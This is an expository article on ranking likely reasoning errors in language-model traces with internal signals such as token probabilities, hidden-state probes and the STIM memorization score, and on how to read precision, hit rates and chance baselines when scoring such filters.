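# Ranking likely reasoning errors with a language model's internal signals before a human check

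## What is ranked, by which signals, and for whom

A large language model is a program that continues text. It reads and writes in tokens, each a word or part of a word, and at every position it computes a probability for each token in its vocabulary. The software picks one token, usually a probable one, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. Given a hard question, current models first write out their working, often at great length, in what is called a reasoning trace. Researchers divide the trace into steps, such as sentences or paragraphs, and the boundaries differ between studies.

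A person cannot check every line of every reasoning trace, so several research groups have looked for scores that show which lines are most likely to be wrong. Many of these scores come from the model's own computation.

### How one wrong number spreads

Take an invented problem. A school buys 14 boxes of 12 pencils, gives 48 pencils away and shares the rest equally among 6 classes. How many pencils does each class get? A model writes:

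1. 14 boxes of 12 pencils make 158 pencils.
2. After the school gives away 48, 110 are left.
3. Divided among 6 classes, that is about 18.3 pencils each.
4. Pencils cannot be split, so each class gets 18.

The product of 14 and 12 is 168, not 158, and the right answer is 20. Step 1 is the first erroneous step, meaning the earliest step that is wrong in itself rather than only because it builds on an earlier mistake. The subtraction and division are done correctly, but on wrong numbers. The model computes every later step from text that contains "158", which makes 110 by far the most probable result of the subtraction. The model cannot erase the error, but it can write a correction later, and some traces contain one.

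A hurried reader will probably stop at the fraction of a pencil in step 3, two steps too late. *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) studies this gap between where an error enters and where it shows. An ordinary step-by-step check tests whether each step follows from the problem and the steps accepted so far, and marks the first step that fails as the error. Wang and colleagues also check whether each step can support the next one. They compared the two methods on a synthetic addition task of adjustable depth, using Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from 2024. Between depth 2 and depth 8, the forward-only method fell from 99.4% to 46.6%, and theirs fell from 98.4% to 56.5%. Deeper problems also have more steps to choose from, so part of the fall would occur even if errors never spread. Their method's change from about one point behind to about ten points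 ahead is better evidence that spreading matters.

Signals from inside the model are similarly restricted. A token's probability depends only on the text before it, so the absurd fraction in step 3 cannot lower the probability the model gave to "158" two lines earlier.

### Three questions that are easy to confuse

After the model answers, a program gives each token or step an error score and sorts them by score. A person or a stronger checker then reads from the top of the list until time runs out. If there are 200 steps and time to check ten, the other 190 go unread. Because the ranking is a first-pass filter, it can be wrong about most of the steps it puts forward and still be useful, as long as those steps contain errors more often than randomly picked ones would. Precision and recall measure this.

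A filter of this kind picks which places to read first, whereas much of the literature predicts whether the final answer is wrong. For example, in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) trained small classifiers to predict whether a response was correct from the internal activations of four open models. The models had seven or eight billion parameters, small and old by the standards of 2026. The classifiers were scored by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher error score than a randomly chosen correct one; 0.5 is chance. For one Mistral model on mathematics questions, a classifier using the activations at the last token of the response reached 0.74. Using the activations at the tokens that state the answer raised this to 0.92.

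That is a strong result about answers, but it helps little with traces. In the pencil example, such a detector would at best flag the final "18", which would not help the reader find the "158". In the same experiment, a classifier applied at the end of the question, before the model had written anything, already reached 0.72. Orgad and colleagues interpret this early signal as reflecting the model's general ability to answer that question. The part of a score that comes from the question's difficulty is the same for every step of the trace, so it cannot help rank the steps.

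Locating the first erroneous step is a third task, and it is stricter than ranking because a method must name one step and gets no credit for naming an adjacent one. A ranked list of five steps with the first error in third place fails this task, but it still helps a reader who planned to check all five. A trace can also reach the right answer through an invalid step, so a correct answer does not rule out an error.

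The survey *Uncertainty Quantification and Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes ranking from calibration. A confidence score ranks well if it separates right from wrong. It is calibrated if, among all the cases that get a score of 0.8, about 80% are right. Deciding which lines to read first requires only a good ranking, because dividing every score by ten leaves the order unchanged. But some line ranks first even in a flawless trace, so a reader can't tell from the ranking alone whether there is an error to find. The survey also cites up to 41% fewer diagnostic errors when a model passes uncertain diagnoses to a specialist. That benefit comes from choosing which whole answers to check, so it doesn't show that a score can find the bad line within one answer.

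### The signals, and what each one requires

The signal that takes the least compute is the probability the model gave each token it wrote. Suppose the model wrote "158" with a probability of 0.55, while giving "168" a probability of 0.40, and then wrote "110" with a probability of 0.99. Sorting by lowest probability puts the real error, "158", first. If the model had given "158" a probability of 0.98, the same rule would have missed it. The rule also raises false alarms wherever several wordings would do equally well, because the model spreads its probability over them.

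Scoring a whole step takes one more decision. The probability of a passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed from everything before it:

p(s | x) = p(s₁ | x) × p(s₂ | s₁, x) × p(s₃ | s₁, s₂, x) × …

Here x is the question and s₁, s₂ and so on are the tokens. Every factor is at most 1, so a long step gets a low product just because it is long. Researchers therefore average the log probabilities (logprobs) or take the minimum over the step. All of these versions need only the output probabilities.

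A second family of signals is based on sensitivity to noise. A researcher adds small random disturbances inside the model and records how much the probability of a written token changes, assuming that the probability of a poorly supported token will change more. This requires control over the running model, which in practice means having its weights, the numbers set in training. Some methods paraphrase the prompt instead, which doesn't require the weights, but they test sensitivity to wording and the model has to generate a new answer for each paraphrase.

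A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on hidden states, the lists of numbers that each layer of the model computes at each token. Orgad and colleagues' detectors are probes. A probe that ranks steps needs training examples of right and wrong steps, and whoever runs it needs access to the hidden states.

More complex methods build a graph of the model's computation. The nodes are internal components that were active while the model wrote a step, and the edges estimate how much one component contributed to another. A classifier then checks the graph for patterns that tend to accompany errors. These methods require access to the model's weights and a good deal of extra tooling.

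The last family of signals compares the trace with the training data. If a continuation is very common in that data, the model may have reproduced it from memory when the problem called for something else. Strictly, this method mixes internal and external information, because it compares the model's behaviour with counts from a corpus. It requires the training corpus or a good substitute, and few developers publish their training corpora.

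Of the 35 entries in Liu and colleagues' overview of uncertainty methods, 22 need access to the model's internals, which in this survey include output probabilities. The other 13 use only the text, and all of them have the model generate several times. Only five of the 35 address uncertainty in the reasoning.

### Who can obtain them at the end of 2026

Outsiders get very few internal signals from the leading closed models, whose developers do not release the weights. According to OpenAI's *Changelog*, GPT-6 Astra, released on 3 September 2026, does not support log probabilities. Some earlier models returned them only for text written without reasoning, and a developer in the OpenAI forum thread *GPT-5.1/5.2* switched reasoning off to get them. Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility* describes a layer that lets software written for OpenAI's models call Claude. The layer ignores requests for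 log probabilities and always returns the field empty.

Google offered log probabilities for its Gemini models and then withdrew them from newer ones. *Unlock Gemini's reasoning* (Dong, 2025) announced a feature that showed the probabilities of the chosen token and its main alternatives. When J_Kvt asked in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models* why Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3.6 Flash returned none, the reply on Google's developer forum was that this is intended for all 3.X models. A developer in another thread, *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?*, had used the feature without trouble until it began returning an error message. J_Kvt could still get log probabilities from the older Gemini 2.5 Flash, but since 18 September 2026 Google has limited the 2.5 models to people who had already used them. It is unclear whether Gemini 4 provides log probabilities, because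 Google's migration guide lists the sampling settings that developers must remove but does not mention log probabilities.

The trace itself is often unavailable too. Anthropic's native interface can return a summary of the model's thinking. Google's returns only the final output unless the caller asks for a summary, according to its Japanese documentation page *Gemini が考えています* ("Gemini is thinking"). A summary may well omit the line containing the 158.

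The people who can use these filters are mainly the developers' own staff and anyone running an open-weight model, whose weights are free to download. Someone with the full text a closed model wrote could run it through an open model and use the open model's probabilities, but these would not be signals from the model that wrote the text.

### Verifiers, the rival approach

A second model can also read the reasoning and judge it. This verifier may be a general language model given suitable instructions, or a process reward model, which is trained to score each step for correctness. Verifiers need only the text, so they work on closed models wherever the trace is visible. They take more compute than token probabilities, because another model has to process the whole trace, sometimes once per step, while the original model computes token probabilities anyway as it writes the answer.

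Verifiers can also produce rankings. Wang and colleagues' system has a language model propose a ranked list of up to five suspect steps. The system then rewrites each one, checks whether the inconsistency disappears, and uses the results to choose one step. An internal signal is therefore worth using only if it finds errors that a verifier misses or reduces how much text the verifier has to process.

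### Why the right answer is hard to establish

To test a filter, researchers need labels showing which steps are wrong, and these can come from people, another model or resampling. People are the obvious authority, and Wang and colleagues used 400 school-mathematics traces in which annotators had marked the first error. But careful annotation is slow, and annotators can disagree about whether a vague sentence counts as a mistake. Labeling with a strong language model costs far less, but a high score against its labels shows only that the filter agrees with that model.

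In resampling, the researcher cuts the trace after each step, has a model complete the solution many times from there, and counts how many completions reach the known correct answer. This doesn't require judging the text of the step. Math-Shepherd, a 2024 method, made resampling a standard way to label steps without human annotators.

These sources can disagree about which step is wrong, even in the four-line pencil example. A person would mark step 1. A judge model that missed the multiplication error might mark step 4, where rounding down leaves two pencils undistributed. For resampling, suppose that 19 of 20 completions succeed from the bare question, 2 of 20 after step 1 (they go back and correct the product) and none after step 2. A rule that passes a step whenever at least one completion succeeds would pass step 1 and mark step 2, even though its subtraction is correct. A rule that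 marks the step with the largest drop in the success rate would mark step 1.

Some researchers insert the errors themselves, so they know exactly where each one is. Wang and colleagues did this with 450 medical traces. This is a reasonable way to test a verifier that reads the text, though inserted errors may differ from natural ones. It can be badly misleading as a test of internal signals, because the model did not choose the inserted words and may assign them a low probability for that reason alone. A low probability can therefore reveal the insertion without showing whether the same signal would catch the model's own mistakes.

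## How to read precision and recall at the top of a ranking

Once a trace has labels, researchers can score a filter by counting how many of its top-ranked items are errors. Papers divide this count by different numbers, sometimes using the same name for the resulting metrics, and random picks can get scores that look good.

### Four scores for one short step

Suppose the model starts the pencil problem with a different sentence: "So 15 boxes of 12 pencils make 170 pencils." If each word, each number and the full stop is one token, the step has ten tokens. Two of them are wrong, "15" because the problem has 14 boxes and "170" because 15 times 12 is 180. Suppose a filter ranks "170" first, "So" second and "15" third. "So" is a false alarm, since the sentence could have started in many other ways.

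Let m be the number of wrong tokens in the step, and h the number of wrong tokens among the k highest-ranked. Then:

- precision at k = h / k, the share of the top k that are wrong;
- recall at k = h / m, the share of all the wrong tokens that are in the top k;
- capped precision at k = h / min(k, m), where min(k, m) is the smaller of the two numbers;
- hit rate at k = 1 if h is at least 1, and 0 otherwise, averaged over all the steps or traces in the test.

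| | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong tokens in the top k | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Precision | 100% | 50% | 67% |
| Capped precision | 100% | 50% | 100% |
| Recall | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| Hit rate | 100% | 100% | 100% |

At k = 3, ordinary precision cannot exceed 67% because the step has only two wrong tokens. Capping removes that limit, but the capped score also ignores the reader's effort in checking "So". The search-engine benchmark *BEIR* (2021) uses the same fraction under the name capped recall. Both names make sense, since the fraction equals precision when k is at most m and recall when k is at least m.

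*Diagnosing Memorization in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning One Token at a Time* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses more confusing names. It ranks tokens by how closely the model's choices follow frequencies in its training data. Its Precision@k is capped precision, and its Recall@k is the hit rate, which *OntologyBench* (2026), a test of biomedical search, calls Hit@k. At k = 1 the two scores must be equal, because each is 1 exactly when the top token is wrong, but the paper reports 45.5% for Precision@1 and 40.5% for Recall@1 on the same word problems.

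### Why the hit rate rises with k

The top three tokens include the top two, so a hit at k = 2 is still a hit at k = 3. The hit rate and recall therefore can't fall as k grows, whatever the filter. Even a random order would produce a rise from k = 1 to k = 3, though Li and colleagues take the rise in their scores as a sign that the method can serve as a first-pass filter.

The size of that rise is easy to work out. Write C(n, k) for the number of ways to choose k items from n. If m of the n tokens are wrong, random picks miss every error only when all k come from the n − m correct tokens, and there are C(n − m, k) ways for that to happen. The chance hit rate is therefore

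1 − C(n − m, k) / C(n, k)

For the ten-token step, this gives 1 − 8/10 = 20% at k = 1, 1 − 28/45 = 38% at k = 2, and 1 − 56/120 = 53% at k = 3. So picking three tokens at random finds an error in more than half of such steps.

The other scores have simpler chance values. Among k random picks, the expected number of errors is k × m/n. Dividing by k gives a chance precision of m/n, or 20% here for every k. Dividing by m gives a chance recall of k/n, or 10%, 20% and 30% for k = 1, 2 and 3. Chance capped precision is 20% at k = 1 and k = 2, then rises to 30% at k = 3 because the divisor stops growing once k passes the number of errors. A rise in capped precision therefore doesn't prove that the signal is useful either.

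### When any token in the wrong step counts

Some tests use a larger target. *Embedding Perturbation may Better Reflect Intermediate-Step Uncertainty in LLM Reasoning* (Wen, He and colleagues, 2026) ranks tokens by how much small disturbances change their probabilities. It counts a success if at least one of the top k tokens is anywhere in the first wrong step. This is reasonable if a person will read the whole step around each flag, but it counts any token in that step as a correct pick, even a comma or the word "the".

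If a response has 200 tokens and the wrong step has 20 of them, the formula gives a chance hit rate of 27% at k = 3 and 41% at k = 5. For long responses, the chance hit rate is close to 1 − (1 − q)^k, where q is the share of tokens in the wrong step. If q is 20%, the rate rises to about 49% at k = 3 and 67% at k = 5. Wen and colleagues' results tables have no row for chance, so a score of 50% at k = 5 could be far above chance or below it, depending on how long the wrong steps were.

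Researchers who look for anomalies in time series, such as sensor readings, have run into the same problem. Many of them used a rule that counts a whole anomalous stretch as found if any moment inside it is flagged. *Navigating the Metric Maze* (2023) recounts the argument that a human operator who gets one alert will examine the rest of the stretch. *Self-Supervised Time-Series Anomaly Detection Using Learnable Data Augmentation* (2024) cites Kim and colleagues, who found that random scores beat the leading methods on most benchmark datasets under this rule but came last when each moment counted separately.

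### Three ways to state the gain over chance

A hit rate needs its chance value beside it, but there are several ways to combine the two. Lift is the filter's score divided by chance. One can also subtract chance and give the difference in percentage points, or divide that difference by the most a filter could have gained:

share of possible gain = (score − chance) / (1 − chance)

Here are all three for an invented filter tested on many steps like the ten-token one.

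| | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hit rate of the filter | 40% | 60% | 74% |
| Chance hit rate | 20% | 38% | 53% |
| Lift | 2.0 | 1.6 | 1.4 |
| Difference | 20 points | 22 points | 21 points |
| Share of possible gain | 25% | 36% | 44% |

As k grows, lift falls, the share of possible gain rises, and the difference rises slightly and then falls. An author could use the same results to claim that the filter works best at k = 1, 2 or 3, depending on the measure.

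Lift falls as k grows, even for a perfect filter. A hit rate can't exceed 100%, so the highest possible lift is 1 divided by chance, or 5 at k = 1 and 1.9 at k = 3. In *A Unified Framework for Rank-based Evaluation Metrics for Link Prediction*, Hoyt, Berrendorf and colleagues (2022) considered dividing by chance when testing programs that fill gaps in databases of facts. They decided against it for scores of this type because the result has no fixed upper limit. They proposed the share of possible gain instead, which is 0 at chance and 1 for a perfect filter on any dataset.

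That makes the share useful for comparing datasets with different chance values. The difference is more concrete for someone deciding whether to use a filter, since 21 points means the reader finds an error in 21 more of every 100 steps than with random picks. Lift is easiest to interpret for plain precision, where a lift of 2 means finding twice as many errors per token read as random picks would.

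### Chance is a weak opponent

Errors don't fall at random places, so a filter can beat chance without detecting errors themselves. In the ten-token step, a rule that flags only numbers has three candidates, "15", "12" and "170", and two of them are wrong. Picking among them at random gives a hit rate of 67% at k = 1 and 100% at k = 2, well above the invented filter's rates. A signal that tends to be high on numbers would gain much of this advantage even if it didn't distinguish right numbers from wrong ones.

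Position can have the same effect. In the traces studied in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues, 2026), the step after which the model could no longer recover typically came 70 to 75% of the way through. No single probe located that step better than a rule based only on the length of the trace.

The design of a test can also create a position effect. *Diagnosing Multi-step Reasoning Failures in Black-box LLMs via Stepwise Confidence Attribution* (2026) tests how well confidence scores identify the first wrong step. It drops every step after the first error to keep later mistakes from influencing the result. The error is then always the last remaining step, so a rule that picks the last step is always right. Such a test needs a position baseline even more than a test on full traces does.

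A long step has more places to go wrong, and some scoring methods also favor length. Wen and colleagues rank sentences by adding up their token scores, which tends to move long sentences up. Comparing their method with simply picking the longest sentence would show how much of the result comes from length. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) made a similar comparison for whole answers. It tested detectors of factual errors in short answers from two open models and found that simple rules based on answer length often did as well as elaborate methods.

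Subhnil and colleagues set a stricter standard before they evaluated their probes. They would conclude that a probe used information in the hidden states only if its AUROC was at least 0.05 higher than that of the strongest baseline without hidden states and the confidence interval for the difference excluded zero.

### What AUROC leaves out when errors are rare

AUROC compares errors with correct items in pairs, so it stays the same however many correct items there are. But the number of correct items matters a great deal to a person reading from the top of the list. If each trace has 500 tokens, one of them wrong, and a filter has an AUROC of 0.95 within each trace, then on average about 25 correct tokens rank above the wrong one.

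Two filters with the same average AUROC of 0.95 can produce very different lists. One might put the wrong token in 26th place in every trace, so a reader who checks the top three tokens would never find it. Another might put it first in 95 traces out of 100 and last in the other five, so the same reader would find it 95% of the time.

Precision, by contrast, depends on how common errors are. *Reasoning-Enhanced Rare-Event Prediction with Balanced Outcome Correction* (2026) gives the relation for a filter that flags everything above a cutoff:

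precision = p × TPR / (p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR)

Here p is the share of items that are errors, TPR (the true positive rate) is the share of errors that the filter flags, and FPR (the false positive rate) is the share of correct items that it flags.

Error rates vary enough in practice to change a filter's precision substantially. In *AgentProcessBench* (Fan, Ye and colleagues, 2026), people labeled 8,509 steps that AI agents took while carrying out tasks with tools such as web search. On one of the four sets of tasks, 31.9% of the steps in failed runs were wrong, against 3.8% in successful runs. A filter that flags 80% of wrong steps and 5% of other steps would have a precision of 88% in the failed runs and 39% in the successful ones. If 1% of steps were wrong, its precision would be 14%. The AUROC could be identical in all three cases. *AgentProcessBench* also counts later steps that depend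 on an error as wrong until the agent corrects it, so its error rates are higher than they would be if it counted only original mistakes.

*Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (2024) says there are no grounds for calling AUROC misleading when events are rare, because it was never meant to reflect the cost of false alarms. *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance* (2024) adds that AUROC means the same thing at every error rate, and that the area under the precision-recall curve, which many people recommend instead, is not always better. If a reader has time to check only three tokens, the relevant score is the one at k = 3, whatever the AUROC is.

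### From wrong solutions to ordinary ones

Li et al. and Wen et al. both score their filters only on solutions with a wrong final answer. Li et al. narrow the test further by ranking only the tokens of one step, which a process reward model has already identified as wrong. A person checking a model's everyday output doesn't know in advance which solutions are wrong.

Suppose a filter flags three tokens in each of 1,000 solutions, 100 of which are wrong. If its hit rate on the wrong solutions is 57%, about what Li and colleagues report at k = 3, a reader who checks all 3,000 flags will find an error in 57 solutions, or about 53 flags for each success. On a benchmark of only the 100 wrong solutions, the same filter would need about five. At the 38% chance rate in that experiment, random picks would find an error in 38 solutions, so the signal adds 19. The hit rate could be lower when the filter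 ranks the tokens of a whole solution, because an error must then outrank far more correct tokens than it would within one step.

A better ranking helps less here than a way to skip correct solutions. Even with a perfect ranking, the reader would check 3,000 flags to find errors in 100 solutions, or 30 flags for each of those solutions. Suppose a detector of wrong answers selects 200 solutions for the reader, 80 of them wrong, and the filter's hit rate stays at 57%. The reader then checks 600 flags and finds an error in about 46 solutions, or 13 flags for each of those. The detector misses 20 wrong solutions but reduces the number of flags to check by four-fifths.

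Some metrics do include correct traces. Wang and colleagues use an F1 score, which they define as the harmonic mean of the share of error-free traces that a method classifies as error-free and the share of faulty traces in which it identifies the first wrong step. The harmonic mean is zero if either share is zero. A ranking alone doesn't classify any trace as error-free, so its F1 score would be zero however good its order was. To score above zero, it needs a cutoff below which it flags nothing, but a cutoff won't remove every false alarm. Wen and colleagues plotted the step scores for a few correct answers and found that they were mostly lower than for wrong answers, but had sharp peaks.

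### A fixed number of flags or a fixed percentage

Wen and colleagues report results for the top three tokens, the top five and the top 1%. Longer responses lower the odds that three or five random picks hit the wrong step, but barely change the odds for a random 1%. Suppose the wrong step has 50 tokens. Three random picks hit it 27% of the time in a 500-token response, but only 5% of the time in a 3,000-token response. The top 1% gives the reader five flags in the short response and 30 in the long one, and the chance hit rate is about 40% in both.

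As responses get longer, a percentage cutoff keeps the chance score (what a random order would get) roughly steady but gives the reader more to check, while a fixed k keeps the reader's work steady but changes the chance score. If a test mixes short and long responses, the chance score has to be calculated for each response and then averaged. Recall at a fixed percentage is simpler because its chance score doesn't depend on length. *Predicting Line-Level Defects by Capturing Code Contexts with Hierarchical Transformers* (2023), which ranks lines of code by how likely they are to contain a defect, reports the share of all defective lines that fall in the top 20%, and a random order would score 20% on average.

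A small fixed k is usually more realistic for human readers. *MBFL-DKMR* (2025), a study of tools that find faults in programs, cites earlier research in which 73.58% of developers looked at no more than the top five entries.

### Measuring the reading itself

Fault localization, the field that builds such tools, has an established measure of effort called the EXAM score. It is the share of the code that a programmer has to read, in ranked order, to reach the fault. *Improving Debugging in Verification-Aware Languages Through Automated Fault Localization* (2026) uses a version that works equally well for reasoning traces:

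EXAM = r / (N − 1)

The score is r/(N − 1), where N is the number of candidates and r is the number of correct ones the reader checks before reaching the error. It is 0 if the error comes first and 1 if it comes last. For example, if a trace has 40 steps and the only wrong one is seventh on the list, the score is 6/39, or about 15%. A random order averages 50%.

Reading the trace from the beginning can be worse than checking steps in random order. If the only wrong step is the 28th of 40, a reader who starts at step 1 checks 27 of the 39 correct steps before reaching it, for a score of 69%. Reading backwards from the end gives a score of 31%. This is another reason to include position rules in a comparison.

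Some systems return only a shortlist, which may not include the error. In that case, *Improving Debugging in Verification-Aware Languages Through Automated Fault Localization* assumes that the programmer checks the remaining lines in random order. If a five-step shortlist like that of Wang and colleagues missed the error in the 40-step trace, a reader would check those five steps and then, on average, 17 more correct steps before finding the error. The score would be 56%, slightly worse than with no list.

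*An Empirical Study of Fault Localization Families and Their Combinations* (2018) points out that most of the EXAM score depends on parts of the list that nobody reads. Suppose one filter puts the error first in half of all 40-step traces and last in the other half, while a second filter always puts it eleventh. The first averages 50% on EXAM and the second 26%, so the second looks much better. But a reader who checks five steps would find the error half the time with the first filter and never with the second. EXAM is worth reporting for readers who will continue until they find the error, and the hit rate within the first k items is worth reporting for readers who will stop there.

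Precision and recall don't measure how much surrounding text a person has to read to check the flagged steps. To judge step 28, a person may have to read several of the 27 steps before it, so checking three flagged steps can mean reading far more than three.

### How precise the scores are

Wen and colleagues note in their results for mathematics problems that with 300 traces, a measured hit rate near 50% has a 95% confidence interval of about ±5.7 percentage points. Their check on larger models used 60 wrong responses, 20 from each of three subjects. With that many cases, the interval is about ±13 points, which is wider than many of the gaps between methods.

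Two filters can be compared more precisely when they are tested on the same traces, because only the traces on which they disagree bear on which is better. Suppose one filter hits in 150 of 300 traces and another in 168. If the first succeeds alone in 10 traces and the second alone in 28, McNemar's exact test, a standard test for paired results, gives a probability of about 0.005 that equally good filters would split at least this unevenly. If they succeed alone in 60 and 78 traces, the probability is about 0.15. The hit rates are the same in both cases, so a reader who sees only those rates can't tell which case applies. Traces of the same problem also tend to resemble each other, which is why Subhnil and colleagues computed their intervals by resampling whole problems.

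Adding more traces doesn't fix wrong labels. Wen and colleagues had GPT-5.2 locate the first wrong step, and its choices matched human judgment in about 91% of the cases they examined. If the label marks the wrong step in 9% of traces, even a perfect filter scores about 91%, or slightly more if it matches some wrong labels by chance. Human labels are imperfect too. In Fan and colleagues' project, two trained annotators gave the same label to 89.1% of steps before they discussed their differences. When labels come from resampling, it can be impossible to calculate the highest score a method could reach. Subhnil and colleagues used between 4 and 16 continuations per step and say this limit is unknown for their labels.

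Bad labels can also raise a score. *The Illusion of Progress* evaluated perplexity, which is based on the average log probability of an answer's tokens, against two sets of labels for the same answers from a Mistral model. Perplexity had an AUROC of 0.85 when answers were labeled correct for sharing enough words with a reference answer. Its AUROC was 0.58 when GPT-4o mini judged correctness, and those labels agreed much better with human judgments. Word overlap depends on the length of an answer, and so do some detectors, so a detector can score well partly because its errors match errors in the labels.

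## Memorization scores that pick out wrong tokens

Li and colleagues rank tokens by how closely the model's choices follow frequencies in its training data. Their paper opens with a word problem in which the model makes an error of a kind they often trace to memorization. In the problem, Rick killed 10 wolves and 15 cougars last night. Today he killed three fewer cougars than last night, and three times as many wolves as cougars, so he killed 12 cougars and 36 wolves. The model wrote 3 × 3 = 9 for today's wolves, with a "3" where the 12 belonged, and so got a two-day total of 46 animals instead of 73.

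STIM (Source-aware Token-level Identification of Memorization), a method published in August 2025, scores tokens for memorization. If models make errors by falling back on common phrases, the tokens with the highest scores should be wrong more often than the others.

### How the score works

For each token, the program takes the 20 candidates the model gave the highest probabilities, including the one it wrote. It counts how often each candidate appears in the training corpus together with a chosen piece of context. The score is the Spearman correlation between the 20 probabilities and the 20 counts.

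Spearman correlation compares orders and ignores sizes. It is 1 if both lists put the candidates in the same order, near 0 if the orders are unrelated, and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. When no two values are tied,

ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where n is the number of candidates and d is the difference between a candidate's ranks in the two lists. Suppose there were only five candidates, which the model ranked 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and the corpus counts ranked 2, 1, 3, 5, 4. Four candidates are one place off, so Σd² is 4 and the correlation is 1 − 24/120 = 0.8.

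STIM calculates the correlation with three different contexts:

- The local score uses the words just before the token. The program finds the longest run of them that occurs in the corpus followed by that token, then counts how often each candidate follows the same run.
- The long-range score uses the question. A method called LERG disturbs the input and measures the effect on the output, which gives the five words of the question that influenced the token most. The program counts how often each candidate occurs together with those words.
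- The mid-range score uses the answer so far. The program finds the shortest stretch of the answer that leads the model to write the same token without seeing the question. LERG again picks five influential words, and the program averages each candidate's co-occurrence counts with them.

The final score is the highest of the three. Li and colleagues call the context that produced it the token's dominant source.

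In one example from Li and colleagues, the question lists two kinds of fruit, pitanga and yumberry, and asks how many times pitanga appears. The model wrongly wrote "appearing 5 times". The "5" had a local score of 0.81, a mid-range score of 0.24 and a long-range score of 0.03. Li and colleagues conclude that the frequent phrase "appearing 5" influenced the model more than the list did. In another example, the model was halving 300 in binary notation and gave 180 instead of 150. The local score was −0.19 and the mid-range score was 0.09. The long-range score was the highest, because 180 often occurs in the corpus alongside numbers and symbols from the question.

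### Odd results at the extremes

The written token is only one of 20 entries in the correlation, so it has limited influence on its own score. In these experiments the model always wrote its most probable token. Suppose that token was the rarest of the 20 continuations in the training data, while the other 19 were in the same order by model probability and by training-data frequency. The written token would be 19 places off and each of the others one place off, but the local score would still be 0.71, close to the score for "appearing 5".

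Suppose the model copies a long passage from a single document. The longest matching run of words then covers much of the passage, and the written token is the only one that follows it anywhere in the corpus, so the other 19 candidates tie at a count of zero. If tied candidates share the average of their ranks, as is usual, the local score is 0.38. This is about half the score of the previous case, even though word-for-word copying is the clearest case of memorization. Most tokens will fall between these extremes, and the other two contexts can raise the final score. Still, STIM is better understood as a measure of how closely the model's whole shortlist follows corpus frequencies than as a test of whether the model memorized the token.

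The model's confidence doesn't affect the score as long as the order of the candidates stays the same. A "158" with a probability of 0.98 can score as high as one with a probability of 0.30. This could help catch confident errors, which a filter for low probabilities misses. But the formula can't distinguish a familiar continuation that is wrong from one that is right, such as "four" after "two plus two is".

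### Four tasks, each with common and rare inputs

Li and colleagues tested STIM on the 13-billion-parameter version of OLMo 2, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, because they needed a model with a public, searchable training corpus. The only other model family they knew of with such a corpus, Pythia, solved fewer than 5% of the problems in GSM8K, a standard set of school math word problems.

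They gave the model four tasks, each with common inputs and rarer variants. The accuracies are for answers with written reasoning.

| Task | Common inputs | Rare inputs | Accuracy, common | Accuracy, rare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word problems | GSM8K | Larger numbers, decimals or binary | 82.0% | 25.6% |
| Formulas | Arithmetic from GSM8K solutions | The same changes | 89.8% | 39.3% |
| Counting | Short lists of fruits with common names | Rarer names or longer lists | 43.1% | 19.2% |
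| Capitalization | Put a book title in title case | Capitalize only the last word | 26.7% | 53.1% |

For each task and input type, they sampled 200 solutions with a wrong final answer. VersaPRM, a process reward model trained on 14 subject areas, scored every step from 0 to 1. They took the first step below 0.9 as the first erroneous step and left out solutions with no such step. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, then identified the wrong tokens in that step. It never identified more than three, so they tested the ranking only up to k = 3.

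The labels have a serious weakness because the prompt tells GPT-4o that the step is wrong and requires it to pick at least one token from a list of candidates. GPT-4o would have had to pick a token even if VersaPRM had chosen a sound step. As evidence that VersaPRM is reliable, Li and colleagues report that GPT-4o found no wrong token in only 0.5% to 2.5% of the chosen steps, but the prompt almost guaranteed a low figure. They don't report having people check the token labels, and in the instructions for their code they call them a "silver label", a common term for labels that fall short of a human gold standard.

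### Results against chance

The scores that Li and colleagues call recall are hit rates, and their precision is capped. These are the averages over the four tasks:

| | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 28.8% | 43.6% | 56.6% |
| Chance hit rate | 13.2% | 26.7% | 38.4% |
| Lift in hit rate | 2.2 | 1.6 | 1.5 |
| Capped precision | 31.2% | 38.8% | 50.5% |
| Chance capped precision | 14.2% | 22.9% | 29.5% |

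At k = 3, the ranking's hit rate is 18.2 points above chance, and the first token accounts for 15.6 of those points. The second token helps a little. Among steps where the first token was not an error, the second was an error in 21% of cases, compared with 16% for a random order.

The gain over chance varied widely by task. At k = 3, the hit rate was 67.0% on word problems (35.2% by chance), 68.0% on formulas (40.7%), 45.5% on counting (37.7%) and 46.0% on capitalization (40.1%). The 5.9-point gain on capitalization may be noise. All twelve of the hit rates by task are multiples of half a percentage point, which suggests 200 steps per task, although the design implies 400. With 200 steps, a hit rate near 46% has a 95% confidence interval of about ±7 points, which is larger than the gain.

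Li and colleagues repeated two tasks with the smaller 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2. On word problems, the hit rates were 38.5%, 58.0% and 64.5%, close to those of the larger model. On capitalization, the hit rate at k = 3 was 50.5%, against 30.9% by chance. That is a gain of 19.6 points, compared with 5.9 for the 13B model, but two-thirds of that difference comes from a lower chance rate. The two models share most of their training data, so the replication doesn't show that STIM would work on a model from another developer.

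The hit rate and capped precision should be equal at k = 1, but even their chance values differ. Chance is 15.5% for the hit rate and 20.9% for capped precision on formulas, and 13.0% and 10.1% on counting. At k = 1, both chance values should be the number of wrong tokens divided by the number of candidates, so the two calculations can't have used the same examples and the same counts. The code's instructions list precision, recall and their chance values as four separate options of one script, but neither the instructions nor the paper explains the difference. The discrepancy hardly affects the main finding, since the lift at k = 1 is about 2.2 on either measure.

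### A filter that runs after the verifier

Li and colleagues propose STIM as a first-pass filter, but in their experiment it runs after the checker, VersaPRM, which processes the whole solution and selects one step. STIM then ranks only the tokens in that step, so it has very little left to narrow down.

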